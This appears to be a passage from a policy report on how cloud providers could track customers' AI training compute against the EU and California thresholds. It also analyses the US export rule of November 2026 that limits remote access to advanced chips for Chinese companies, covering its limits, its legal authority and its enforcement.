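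The table's figures are also based on all 2,048 GPUs training one model, although AWS doesn't promise a fast connection between the separate blocks they would come in. At 40 per cent utilisation and with 16-bit numbers, a single block of 64 machines would take 571 days to reach the threshold with H100s, or 251 days with B200s. Both are longer than AWS will rent a block.

Even the full 2,048 GPUs could not in practice reach a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, because it would take nearly four years with H100s and about 21 months with B200s. Heim and colleagues estimated that a developer would need around 60,000 H100s to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. That seems too high, because about 38,000 would be enough, and 60,000 would reach 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time.

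### The thresholds in force in late 2026

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass this threshold. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It can still try to show that the model does not pose systemic risk.

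These duties have applied since August 2025, though developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Amendments to the EU's AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI but rolled back nothing already in force. In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed 10²⁵ as the EU's threshold.

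Many people think this figure is out of date. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Erben and colleagues propose using a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

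California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times as high, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning along with the original training.

President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same figure for training runs until President Trump revoked it. The order also had a test for computing clusters, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives as more than 10²⁰ operations per second with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. That is the peak speed of about 101,000 H100s. Cloud providers could easily apply such a test by comparing it directly with a customer's order or quota. But it would miss smaller clusters that run for longer. The 2,048 B200s that could reach the EU's threshold in 63 days have less than 5 per cent of the required speed.

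The EU and California both place these duties on the model's developer, not on the cloud provider that rents out the chips. A provider that kept its own count would therefore be checking the developer's report or alerting the regulator to a missing one.

### Keeping a running total

Egan and Heim proposed that providers track each customer's chip-hours (one chip rented for one hour) and set warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold. At 40 per cent utilisation and with 16-bit numbers, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours or 3.1 million B200-hours. Heim and colleagues consider billing records a good basis for this count because customers would find them very difficult or impossible to alter. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that providers also review usage data and logs of which clusters each customer received, to audit the customer's total.

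Suppose a provider sets warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the EU's threshold. A customer that starts a run on 2,048 H100s would trigger the first warning on day 71 and the second on day 114. The provider then asks the customer to declare what it is doing and checks the answer against its own records.

A reservation order includes the number of chips and the end date, so the provider doesn't have to wait for a warning. Six months on 2,048 H100s comes to about 9 million H100-hours, more than enough for 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider could require a declaration before completing the sale. Running totals are more useful for customers who rent on demand, since their orders have no end date.

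The developer can also realistically make an early declaration. Erben and colleagues describe how its plans become firmer as training approaches. It may start planning the infrastructure up to a year ahead, when its estimates are still very uncertain. It commits the chips and settles the configuration between a few days and two weeks before training starts. By then it can state how many chips each phase will use, the utilisation it expects, the number format, and the shortest and longest likely duration. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify the Commission at this point. A provider that waited for the warning on day 71 would be asking for information the developer could have given more than two months earlier.

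The provider also has to choose which utilisation to assume. At 60 per cent instead of 40, the warnings would come on days 48 and 76. A high assumption seems sensible for warnings, because an early warning does little harm when it only leads to a question, and the customer can supply evidence that its real utilisation is lower. A high assumption would be unfair as the basis for a fine.

Chip-hours also accumulate when a customer serves a finished model to users, and neither threshold covers that work. A company that ran a chatbot constantly on 800 H100s would use 7 million H100-hours in a year without training anything. A provider could reduce this problem by counting only the last nine months, because longer training runs make little economic sense. The chatbot company would then need about 1,070 H100s to reach the same total.

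A running total of operations is almost useless for the largest customers. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster with the computing power of 300,000 H100s, like the one Anthropic rents from xAI, can do 10²⁵ operations in less than a day, so it would trigger a warning every day. For these customers, the provider needs to know how much of the total went into training, and into which model.

### Telling training from serving

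In interviews with Heim and colleagues, six providers said they often collect technical data on their customers' work to optimise their services. Some of these data also give clues about whether a customer is training a model or serving one.

| Data | What they can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | The number and type of chips, the hours and the kind of network | The same cluster can train a model or serve one |
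| Network traffic | Training involves regular exchanges among the servers and little contact with the internet | Customers can change the pattern, probably at some cost in speed |
| Power | Training draws power in different patterns from serving | A meter for a whole building may cover many customers |
| Readings from the GPU | Power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is | The provider may have little access to them on encrypted machines |

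Researchers have trained software to sort workloads using such data. Heim and colleagues cite a test in which one such program distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. They doubt it would do as well in a commercial cloud, because researchers in this field mostly ran the workloads themselves, with similar software and only a few kinds of hardware.

In June 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reported a more demanding test. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, taking nine readings a second apart, including power, temperature and memory use. Their software separated training from all other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, without access to the customer's code, data or model.

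Training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much arithmetic as only processing the text, because the computer must also calculate corrections to the model. The extra arithmetic uses energy, and a developer can spread out that energy use but can't eliminate it without giving up the training.

Accuracy fell when the researchers disguised training as something else. The designers of the hardest disguises knew how an earlier version of the software worked. The software detected only 43 to 87 per cent of training disguised in these ways when that kind of disguise was new to it. It detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training on several GPUs at once, because communication between the chips provides more evidence. This is encouraging because all large runs use many GPUs, but the largest machines in the test had eight, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP typically needs hundreds or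 thousands.

The software was also often wrong more than half the time on data-centre GPUs when its training examples came from a single model of consumer graphics card. With examples from a wide range of chips, it correctly classified nearly all undisguised work, even on a GPU model it had not encountered. A provider would therefore want to test its software again whenever it installed a new generation of chips, but probably wouldn't have to retrain it from scratch.

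Power data alone can be enough to distinguish training from other work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of activity, including an idle GPU. Their software sorted the recordings into training, serving and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the GPU updated the model's weights.

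Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training. Their improved software detected at least 99 per cent of three of them and 48 to 88 per cent of the fourth. Adding a rule that looked for the drop in power raised the last figure to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. If a disguise slowed the 143-day run on 2,048 H100s by as much, the run would take 199 to 465 days, and the extra computing time could easily cost more than complying with the law.

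These results come from a single GPU and models with no more than 21 billion parameters. Every training recording also contained at least one complete update of the weights, but a five-second sample of a much larger run might not contain one. Nobody has published a comparable test on a cluster of thousands of GPUs. The nearest evidence is a study of Microsoft's data centres, cited by Rahman and Tajdari, which found systematic differences in power use between training and serving.

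A probe's major advantage is that it doesn't rely on the GPU's own readings, which whoever controls the machine's software can falsify. A cloud customer would find it difficult to falsify them, since the provider normally controls the layer beneath the customer's virtual machine. The advantage matters more when the data centre's operator is under suspicion. But someone has to install the probe and protect it from tampering, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would probably need to monitor the site continuously.

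### False alarms

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study had measured how often power data produce false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari have since reported that, with their nine readings, the software wrongly labelled 3.06 per cent of non-training work as training.

Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on how many customers the provider checks. Suppose a cloud has 10,000 jobs running and 100 of them are training. If the same rates applied to whole jobs, the software would flag 99 of the 100 training jobs and wrongly flag 303 of the other 9,900, so about three out of four alarms would be false.

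The provider can avoid most of these errors by checking only jobs large enough to reach the threshold. If 200 jobs were that large and half of them were training, the software would still flag 99 correctly but make only three mistakes. This is a good reason to measure chip-hours first and classify jobs afterwards.

Rahman and Tajdari's software gives a probability, so its user can also decide how high that probability must be before the software raises an alarm. A regulator looking for secret training might accept many false alarms to miss very little. A cloud provider would probably require a higher probability because it doesn't want to accuse its own customers.

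Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if every alarm led to a report to the government. They recommend that providers follow up uncertain cases first and compare the results with what customers have declared. An alarm that contradicts a customer's declaration deserves an investigation, but one that matches a training run the customer has already declared needs no further action.

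### Runs with several stages

Developers rarely train a large model in one continuous run. They might pretrain it, use another model to generate training data, and then improve it through reinforcement learning. The Commission adds up the compute used in these stages, so the total can reach 10²⁵ FLOP even if no single stage does.

| Stage | H100s | Days | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
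| Pretraining | 2,048 | 100 | 40% | 7.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating private training data | 512 | 60 | 20% | 0.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning | 2,048 | 90 | 20% | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | | | 10.7 × 10²⁴ |

To detect this model, a provider would have to total the customer's compute across jobs rather than count each job separately. But if it assumed 40 per cent utilisation throughout, it would estimate 14.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third more than the true figure.

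Classification software could also make the opposite mistake and label computation that counts toward the threshold as serving. When a developer generates training data, a finished model produces text, just as it does for paying users. Reinforcement learning also includes long periods in which the model attempts tasks and the GPUs do the same kind of work as in serving. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp report results for reinforcement learning as a separate category. If a provider subtracted everything that looked like serving, it might leave out much of the computation that the law counts. For Reflection's Beam model, reinforcement learning used more than twice as many GPU-hours as pretraining, so the error could be large.

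The Commission's definition also depends on facts that a usage meter can't measure. If a developer generates 100 training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. But it can leave out the computation used for generating data that it makes public, failed experiments, safety tests, and training separate models that only score the main model's answers. This excluded work still uses chip-hours, so a provider's total will often be higher than the total under the Commission's definition.

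The customer's use measured by the provider can also be lower than the total that counts toward the threshold. When a developer builds on an existing model's weights, the Commission includes the computation used to train that model. That training may have happened years earlier on another company's chips, so the provider would have no record of it.

For these reasons, a provider can't determine on its own whether a model has passed the threshold. It can report that a customer has used enough computing power to pass it, and the developer then has to explain how it used that power. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for each phase of training instead of logs from individual GPUs. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, some hardware fails about every half hour, which makes detailed logs unwieldy.

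The calculation would become harder if developers updated their models continuously instead of training them in separate runs, because there would be no obvious date on which to start counting. Erben and colleagues propose that a developer give notice when it commits to a training programme that it expects to exceed the threshold within a set period.

### Combining the records of several providers

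A customer that spreads its use over several providers may stay below the threshold at each one even though its combined use is above it. Providers could address this by sharing information. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests a platform modelled on banks' anti-fraud arrangements, and cites section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets American financial institutions share information about suspected money laundering and protects them from being sued for doing so.

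The banking model would need some changes, because banks use section 314(b) voluntarily, when something looks suspicious. If a customer used 40 per cent of a threshold at each of three providers, none of them would have reason to suspect anything. They would discover the total of 120 per cent only if all three reported routinely.

A competitor could learn from routine reports how quickly an AI company was expanding and perhaps when it would finish its next model. Sastry and colleagues warn that such records would attract both commercial and government spies, and that even a regulator's employee who moved to an AI company could do serious damage. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models themselves, so customers would object if these companies could read each other's reports. It would be safer for providers to send their figures to an independent body or a regulator, which would add them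 up and contact a provider only when a customer came near the threshold.

The reports could be short, since the body would need only each customer's ultimate parent company, chip type, chip-hours and dates. Providers should report chip-hours instead of FLOP, so that all the figures use the same assumptions about utilisation and number format.

Providers could exempt small customers by reporting only those who had used at least a tenth of the EU's threshold, or about 700,000 H100-hours. That much computing costs around $3.2 million at the $4.50 an hour that Nebius charges, so nearly all students, researchers and small businesses would be exempt.

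Chips rented through a reseller are counted twice if the large cloud reports renting them to the reseller and the reseller reports them again under its own customer's name. Each report should therefore state whether the customer is the final user. The newer and smaller cloud companies that large developers now use would also have to report.

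## Applying a legal cap on rented computing power

Neither the EU nor California requires cloud providers to count the computing power their customers use, but the United States now comes close to requiring it for one group of customers. Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has limited how much computing power a data centre outside the US may supply, without a licence, to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Its export rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", works mainly by restricting the supply of chips to the data centre, because export law controls goods and BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export.

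### Renting what they could not buy

US export controls have made it hard for Chinese companies to buy the most advanced AI chips since October 2022. A year later, BIS extended the controls to chips sold in other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not expressly mention rental. The consultant Paul Triolo, quoted in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), explains that companies in Southeast Asia could legally buy the GPUs and rent them to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon appeared regularly on lists of the ten largest importers of these chips, according to National Law Review (2026).

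Known rentals vary widely in size. *Closing the Loopholes* (Yuan, 2025) reports that Shenzhen University spent nearly $28,000 on an AWS account to use A100s and H100s. At Nebius's current price for an H100, that amount would rent one eight-GPU machine for about a month.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, rents on a far larger scale. In *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 interview with Schneider, the analyst Dylan Patel described it as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. He estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He believed that ByteDance and other Chinese companies accounted for a lot of the added capacity.

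At least one of these arrangements produced a leading model. In the Hindustan Times article *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cites a White House statement that the Chinese lab Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand.

### When a chip supplier needs a licence

The new limit is in section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. It measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. A company that supplies hardware to a data centre needs a licence if all of these statements are true:

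1. The order includes controlled AI chips, servers that contain them, or related software or technology. Under the thresholds in Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more qualifies, as do some slower chips that pack a lot of speed into a small area.
2. The data centre is outside the United States.
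3. It provides or will provide computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.
4. That computing power comes to more than 12,000,000 TPP, at one data centre or several linked ones.
5. The supplier knows this or is aware that it is highly probable.
6. The customers use the computing power for something other than recommending products or content.

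BIS decides applications case by case, and the usual license exceptions don't apply. The embargo list has 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China.

The 2024 proposal for checking cloud customers did not require identifying a customer's ultimate parent company. This information is essential under the new rule, because a subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in Shanghai.

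Suppliers also have to consider whom the data centre's customers work for. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that the rule covers a customer from outside China that trains models for a Chinese company, helps to train them or provides models to such a company. The last condition is so broad that it might well cover a Swedish startup that rented 1,000 H100s and sold access to its chatbot to a firm in Shenzhen.

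To show that it lacked knowledge, a supplier must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. The information must cover whether any customers are under the "direct or indirect ownership or control" of people or companies from the listed countries. If the data centre refuses to answer or cannot, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale.

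This question about ownership is broader than the licence test. Suppose a company has its headquarters and ultimate parent in Singapore, but one of its shareholders lives in Shanghai. The data centre should find out about the shareholder, but the company would not obviously count as Chinese. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may intend "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership, so a cautious supplier would investigate further before shipping.

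The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States because, as National Law Review points out, chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without reaching this limit, even though 800 in Japan would exceed it.

### Chips that are already in place

A data centre may start renting to Chinese companies years after it buys its chips. If the data centre goes over the limit, BIS treats the change as a "transfer (in-country)", a legal term for a change in the user or purpose of controlled goods within a foreign country. The operator then needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that data centres run by US companies get no exception. Suppliers that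 ship without a licence must warn their customers about the licence requirement, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to these companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS has not defined "significant" for this purpose. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it is reasonable to expect the word to include anything over 12,000,000 TPP.

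WilmerHale also finds that BIS does not identify the legal prohibition that such a licence would lift. Under the rule, operators that carry on without a licence "face future export restrictions" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). That threat is serious for a data centre that needs the next generation of Nvidia chips, but much weaker for one that plans to run its current chips until they wear out.

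The exception for recommender systems covers software that ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content. A Chinese video company can rent any number of chips to choose which clip a user sees next, provided the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The exception excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. The customer must also use the computing power for nothing else. An operator can't confirm this from billing records, because a company that rents thousands of GPUs for recommendations could get the same bill if it trained a language model on them at night.

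### One limit for all covered customers

Lawyers' summaries differ on whether each Chinese company gets its own allowance. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a limit on access for "a company". WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access that the covered companies, in the plural, receive at a data centre. The rule's own wording, quoted in Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), refers to data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute to companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau". (D:5 is BIS's label for the embargoed countries.)

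Although the plural alone doesn't settle the matter, the better reading is that all covered customers of a data centre share one limit, because the threshold describes what the data centre provides rather than what a customer receives. Under this reading, two unrelated Chinese companies that each rent 500 H100s from the same building would together exceed the limit. An operator that gave each customer its own allowance would be taking a considerable legal risk until BIS ruled otherwise.

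Because the limit is shared, even small customers count towards it. If 800 Chinese customers rent one H100 each, the data centre is over the limit, although none of them could train a large model. The operator therefore has to find out who owns even its smallest customers. Egan and Heim's proposal would have checked only the largest users.

The limit also applies to each data centre, so it does not really cap how much computing power any one company can rent. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated operators without any operator exceeding the limit. The developer could use the 2,100 chips for separate experiments or to serve a finished model, though not easily for a single large training run.

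Splitting the chips among one operator's sites is harder. Data centres count as linked if a network, even a purely digital one, joins them so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole". Large clouds connect their sites for many of these purposes, and Morrison Foerster advises operators to work out whether BIS might count their sites together. If BIS treated all of a large cloud's foreign data centres as one, every Chinese customer of that cloud outside the US would share the same 12,000,000 TPP.

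### What 12,000,000 TPP allows

For an H100 with 16-bit numbers, TPP is 989.4 × 16, or about 15,830. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the speed but halves the bits, so TPP is the same. National Law Review uses the figure 15,832 and calculates that the 758th H100 takes a data centre over the limit.

At 40 per cent utilisation, the 757 chips within the limit can perform:

757 × 989.4 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP per year

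This is just below the EU's training threshold of 10²⁵. The table applies the same calculation to other chips, using TPP figures from the National Law Review.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within the limit | FLOP per year with 16-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 9.4 × 10²⁴ |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 | 9.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |
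| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

The B300 is an exception because its higher score comes from its speed with 4-bit numbers. It is about as fast as a B200 with 16-bit numbers, so the limit allows a third less 16-bit training on B300s than on B200s.

Customers who rent whole racks can get slightly less computing power. Four racks of 72 B200s each total 10.4 million TPP, and a fifth rack would exceed the limit. With B300s, the most they can rent is three racks, or 216 chips. Moonshot almost certainly used more than that for Kimi K3.

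TPP is a better unit for a legal limit than AWS's vCPUs, since a fixed amount of TPP doesn't allow more computing power with each new generation of chips. It is also easy to apply, because an operator multiplies the number of chips by a published figure and doesn't need to know the utilisation, the length of the job or anything about the customer's model. But the limit covers serving models as well as training them, so a Chinese company with a popular chatbot can reach it too.

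The limit doesn't quite rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, either. With 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation, such a run takes 386 days on 757 H100s, well over the nine months that Epoch AI considers the longest worthwhile run. It takes 258 days if utilisation rises to 60 per cent, or 193 days at 40 per cent with 8-bit numbers. The largest runs are out of reach under any of these assumptions. One the size of Grok 4's would take about 53 years under the first set.

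### A comparison with the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, under the Biden administration, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for some countries. It also created a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

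The AI Diffusion Rule allowed small orders without a licence, up to 26,900,000 in total processing performance (TPP) per customer per year. The White House said this was roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs. The new limit is less than half that, so WilmerHale expects more companies to reach it.

The two figures measure different things, however. The old allowance covered chips a customer bought, so a customer could have accumulated about 5,100 GPUs over three years. The new limit covers access to chips someone else owns, and it stays at 757 H100s however long the customer rents. A data centre can also hold any number of chips if it rents few enough of them to Chinese companies.

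In its May 2025 guidance, BIS had used a much higher figure, telling exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. 757 H100s draw about one megawatt, excluding cooling.

### The older 50 per cent test

Section 744.23, which dates from 2023, can require a licence for a data centre that stays below 12,000,000 TPP. It covers chips exported "for an entity" that is from China. BIS now interprets it to include a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power, and any purchase the company makes through someone else.

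Four imaginary data centres outside the US show how the two tests differ. In each, one Chinese company is the only covered customer.

| H100s in the data centre | H100s the Chinese company rents | More than 12,000,000 TPP? | More than half of the computing power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 600 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 700 | No | No |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |

Only the second avoids both tests. The first shows why being small doesn't exempt a data centre that exists mainly to serve one Chinese customer.

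Nvidia has reportedly demanded that its cloud partners sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese firms. This condition resembles the older test and would do little to help a partner meet the new one. A partner with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and satisfy Nvidia, but that would be more than six times the legal limit. Nvidia's condition would also allow a partner to rent more chips to Chinese companies as it found more customers elsewhere, while the legal limit stays the same.

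### The case for the rule

BIS (2026) argues that companies should not be able to get around chip restrictions by renting chips in third countries. If the government refuses to let a Chinese lab buy 5,000 H100s because of what it might train, the same reason applies to renting them, since the lab can download the finished weights without having the chips.

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's stated aim of hindering companies from countries of concern that want to train advanced models on US chips. The calculation for Grok 4 shows that the rule can do this at the scale of frontier training. The rule may also discourage smuggling, because it separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use. Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt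 if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports on the number of chips, their TPP and their destination. These reports are a useful start for later checks on what a data centre rents out.

Fedasiuk calls the rule long overdue. He thinks officials were more willing to act because of the scandal that had led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to step down days earlier. That may explain the timing, but the gap was already well known. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a "path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips.

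The Institute also describes a US policy of selling H200s to China, which fits awkwardly with the new rule. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so a Chinese company might get permission to install H200s at home while a Malaysian data centre needed a licence to rent it the same chip. The US government would have more power over the rented chips, because it could press the operator to cut off access but can't easily take back a chip installed in Shenzhen.

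### Doubts about BIS's authority

BIS advised in January 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power is not subject to export controls, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider doesn't ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. Fedasiuk recalls that the Commerce Department considered regulating computing power as early as the mid-2000s, until its lawyers concluded it lacked the authority.

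The Remote Access Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would supply that authority by letting BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled hardware through the internet or the cloud. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The Senate version has sponsors from both parties, including Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Ron Wyden, but has not yet passed. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

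BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, and WilmerHale infers that the agency thought it needed a change in the law. This is awkward for the government but not decisive, because an agency may ask for explicit authority to avoid a lawsuit it expects to win, and because the bill would go further than the rule, since it could cover data centres inside the United States.

The government's best reply is that section 744.24 mostly regulates the supply of chips. BIS has long required licences for goods based on how the buyer will use them, and a seller that ships 2,000 GPUs to a foreign data centre is plainly exporting goods. Courts would probably accept that part of the rule more readily. The argument is much weaker for chips that a data centre lawfully imported years ago. An operator that only gives a new customer a password is providing a service, and BIS had earlier advised that its rules did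 not cover such services. A challenge is therefore most likely to succeed for existing data centres.

BIS also issued the rule without asking for comments first. Johnson reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to do so. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and can still revise the rule, but companies must follow it in the meantime.

### Were the earlier leases already illegal?

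BIS says that the 50 per cent test is not new and that the phrase "for an entity" has always covered chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company that would be the main remote user. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

National Law Review ridicules this as a prohibition that supposedly existed for years without anyone noticing. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims "contestable". An operator that read the published advice before signing a lease had good reason to think the lease was lawful. BIS had also told bona fide data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using chips they already had, in guidance summarised in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

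BIS has a stronger argument if a Chinese company chose the chips, paid for the building and rented all of it for five years, since one could fairly say that the supplier exported the chips for that company. The argument is weaker against a general-purpose cloud that found one Chinese customer using 55 per cent of its machines, particularly if the customer arrived after the chips did. Punishing that operator under an interpretation that BIS spelled out only in 2026 would be unfair and would discourage others from coming forward.

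### Whether the limit is too low

WilmerHale calls the limit "notably low". A data centre can reach it with 95 eight-GPU machines, well under half of what one company can book through AWS's Capacity Blocks. Renting 757 H100s at Nebius's price costs about $30 million a year, a large bill for a startup but tiny compared with the leading developers' contracts.

A higher limit would allow training that the government wants to prevent. DeepSeek claimed that it trained its model on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, according to Yuan. The H800 has slower links to other chips than the H100 but does arithmetic about as fast, so 2,000 of them count for nearly 32 million TPP. Even the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance would have been too small for that cluster. Under the new limit, a developer with 757 H100s would need about 2.6 times as long to do the same computation, if it kept them equally busy, so the limit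 would have slowed DeepSeek down but might not have stopped it.

Exceeding the limit also triggers a licence application rather than an automatic ban, so BIS could approve harmless uses such as a Chinese carmaker's crash simulations. That answer is convincing only if BIS decides quickly. A customer who needs 800 GPUs for two months can't wait six months for a decision, and an operator has little reason to hold the chips for that customer during a shortage.

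The low limit is hardest to defend when many small customers share it. BIS could keep the limit at 12,000,000 TPP but not count any corporate group that rents fewer than, say, 50 H100s from the same operator. The largest runs would remain out of reach because they need far more chips than that, and the operator could concentrate its checks on larger customers. It would still have to add up the chips rented by each group's subsidiaries, because otherwise a developer could split its work among subsidiaries that each rent 49.

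### Who loses business

Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that the rule would raise Chinese AI companies' costs and slow their innovation. Li also called it great news for Chinese chipmakers, which now have the whole Chinese market to themselves. If they use the extra income to improve their products, the US will lose both the sales and its control over the chips that Chinese developers use.

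Those chipmakers can't currently meet demand. Triolo says Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips but that domestic supply could begin to catch up in 2027. The rule is therefore likely to have its greatest effect in its first year or two. It may also speed up Beijing's push for home-grown chips, which was already under way after four years of US controls.

Foreign data centres lose Chinese customers and must pay for more checks. In the present shortage, most operators can easily rent their chips to someone else. But an operator that borrowed against a long lease to a Chinese company could be in real trouble, because its lender may have approved that particular tenant.

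Data centre operators that don't serve Chinese customers still have to prove it. A supplier needs information about a data centre's customers before it can safely ship, and some operators will be reluctant to give a customer list to a company that may also sell to their competitors. A supplier could reduce this problem by accepting a signed statement of the total TPP the operator provides to covered companies, with an independent auditor checking the records behind it. BIS would have to confirm that this is sufficient information.

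### The first test of enforcement

Fedasiuk expects everything to depend on enforcement. BIS must rely heavily on what foreign operators tell their suppliers, and an operator with a profitable Chinese customer has an obvious reason not to look too hard for the customer's parent company. The presumption against operators that refuse to answer helps, but it does nothing about operators that lie.

BIS can put pressure on individual suppliers by notifying them in writing that they need a licence for a particular customer. According to Legal 500, it also says it is pursuing further penalties for companies and countries that evade the rule, including import restrictions and placement on the Entity List. Being listed could cut off an operator's access to Nvidia's next chips, which would hurt most operators far more than losing one tenant.

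It is less clear how strictly BIS will apply the rule. Its announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it. BIS now has to decide the licence applications. Operators with existing Chinese customers will need an answer by 17 February 2027, and any that don't get one will have to choose between shutting off those customers' machines and risking their future supply of chips.

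## Refusing, suspending or cutting off a customer

A data-centre operator that can't get a licence for its Chinese customers may have to switch off their machines. Any provider that wants to stop a training run can also switch off the customer's machines or take one of several milder measures. These options differ in how quickly they work and how much harm they do if the provider is wrong.

### From a refused request to a closed account

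| Response | What it stops | How fast it works | Can the provider undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a quota increase | Growth beyond the current limit | At once, but only when the customer asks for more | Yes, by approving a later request |
| Decline to renew a reservation | All use after the end date | Within six months for an AWS Capacity Block, but years for a long contract | Only if nobody else has taken the chips |
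| Reduce the quota | New launches, including replacements for failed machines | At once for launches, while running machines continue | Yes |
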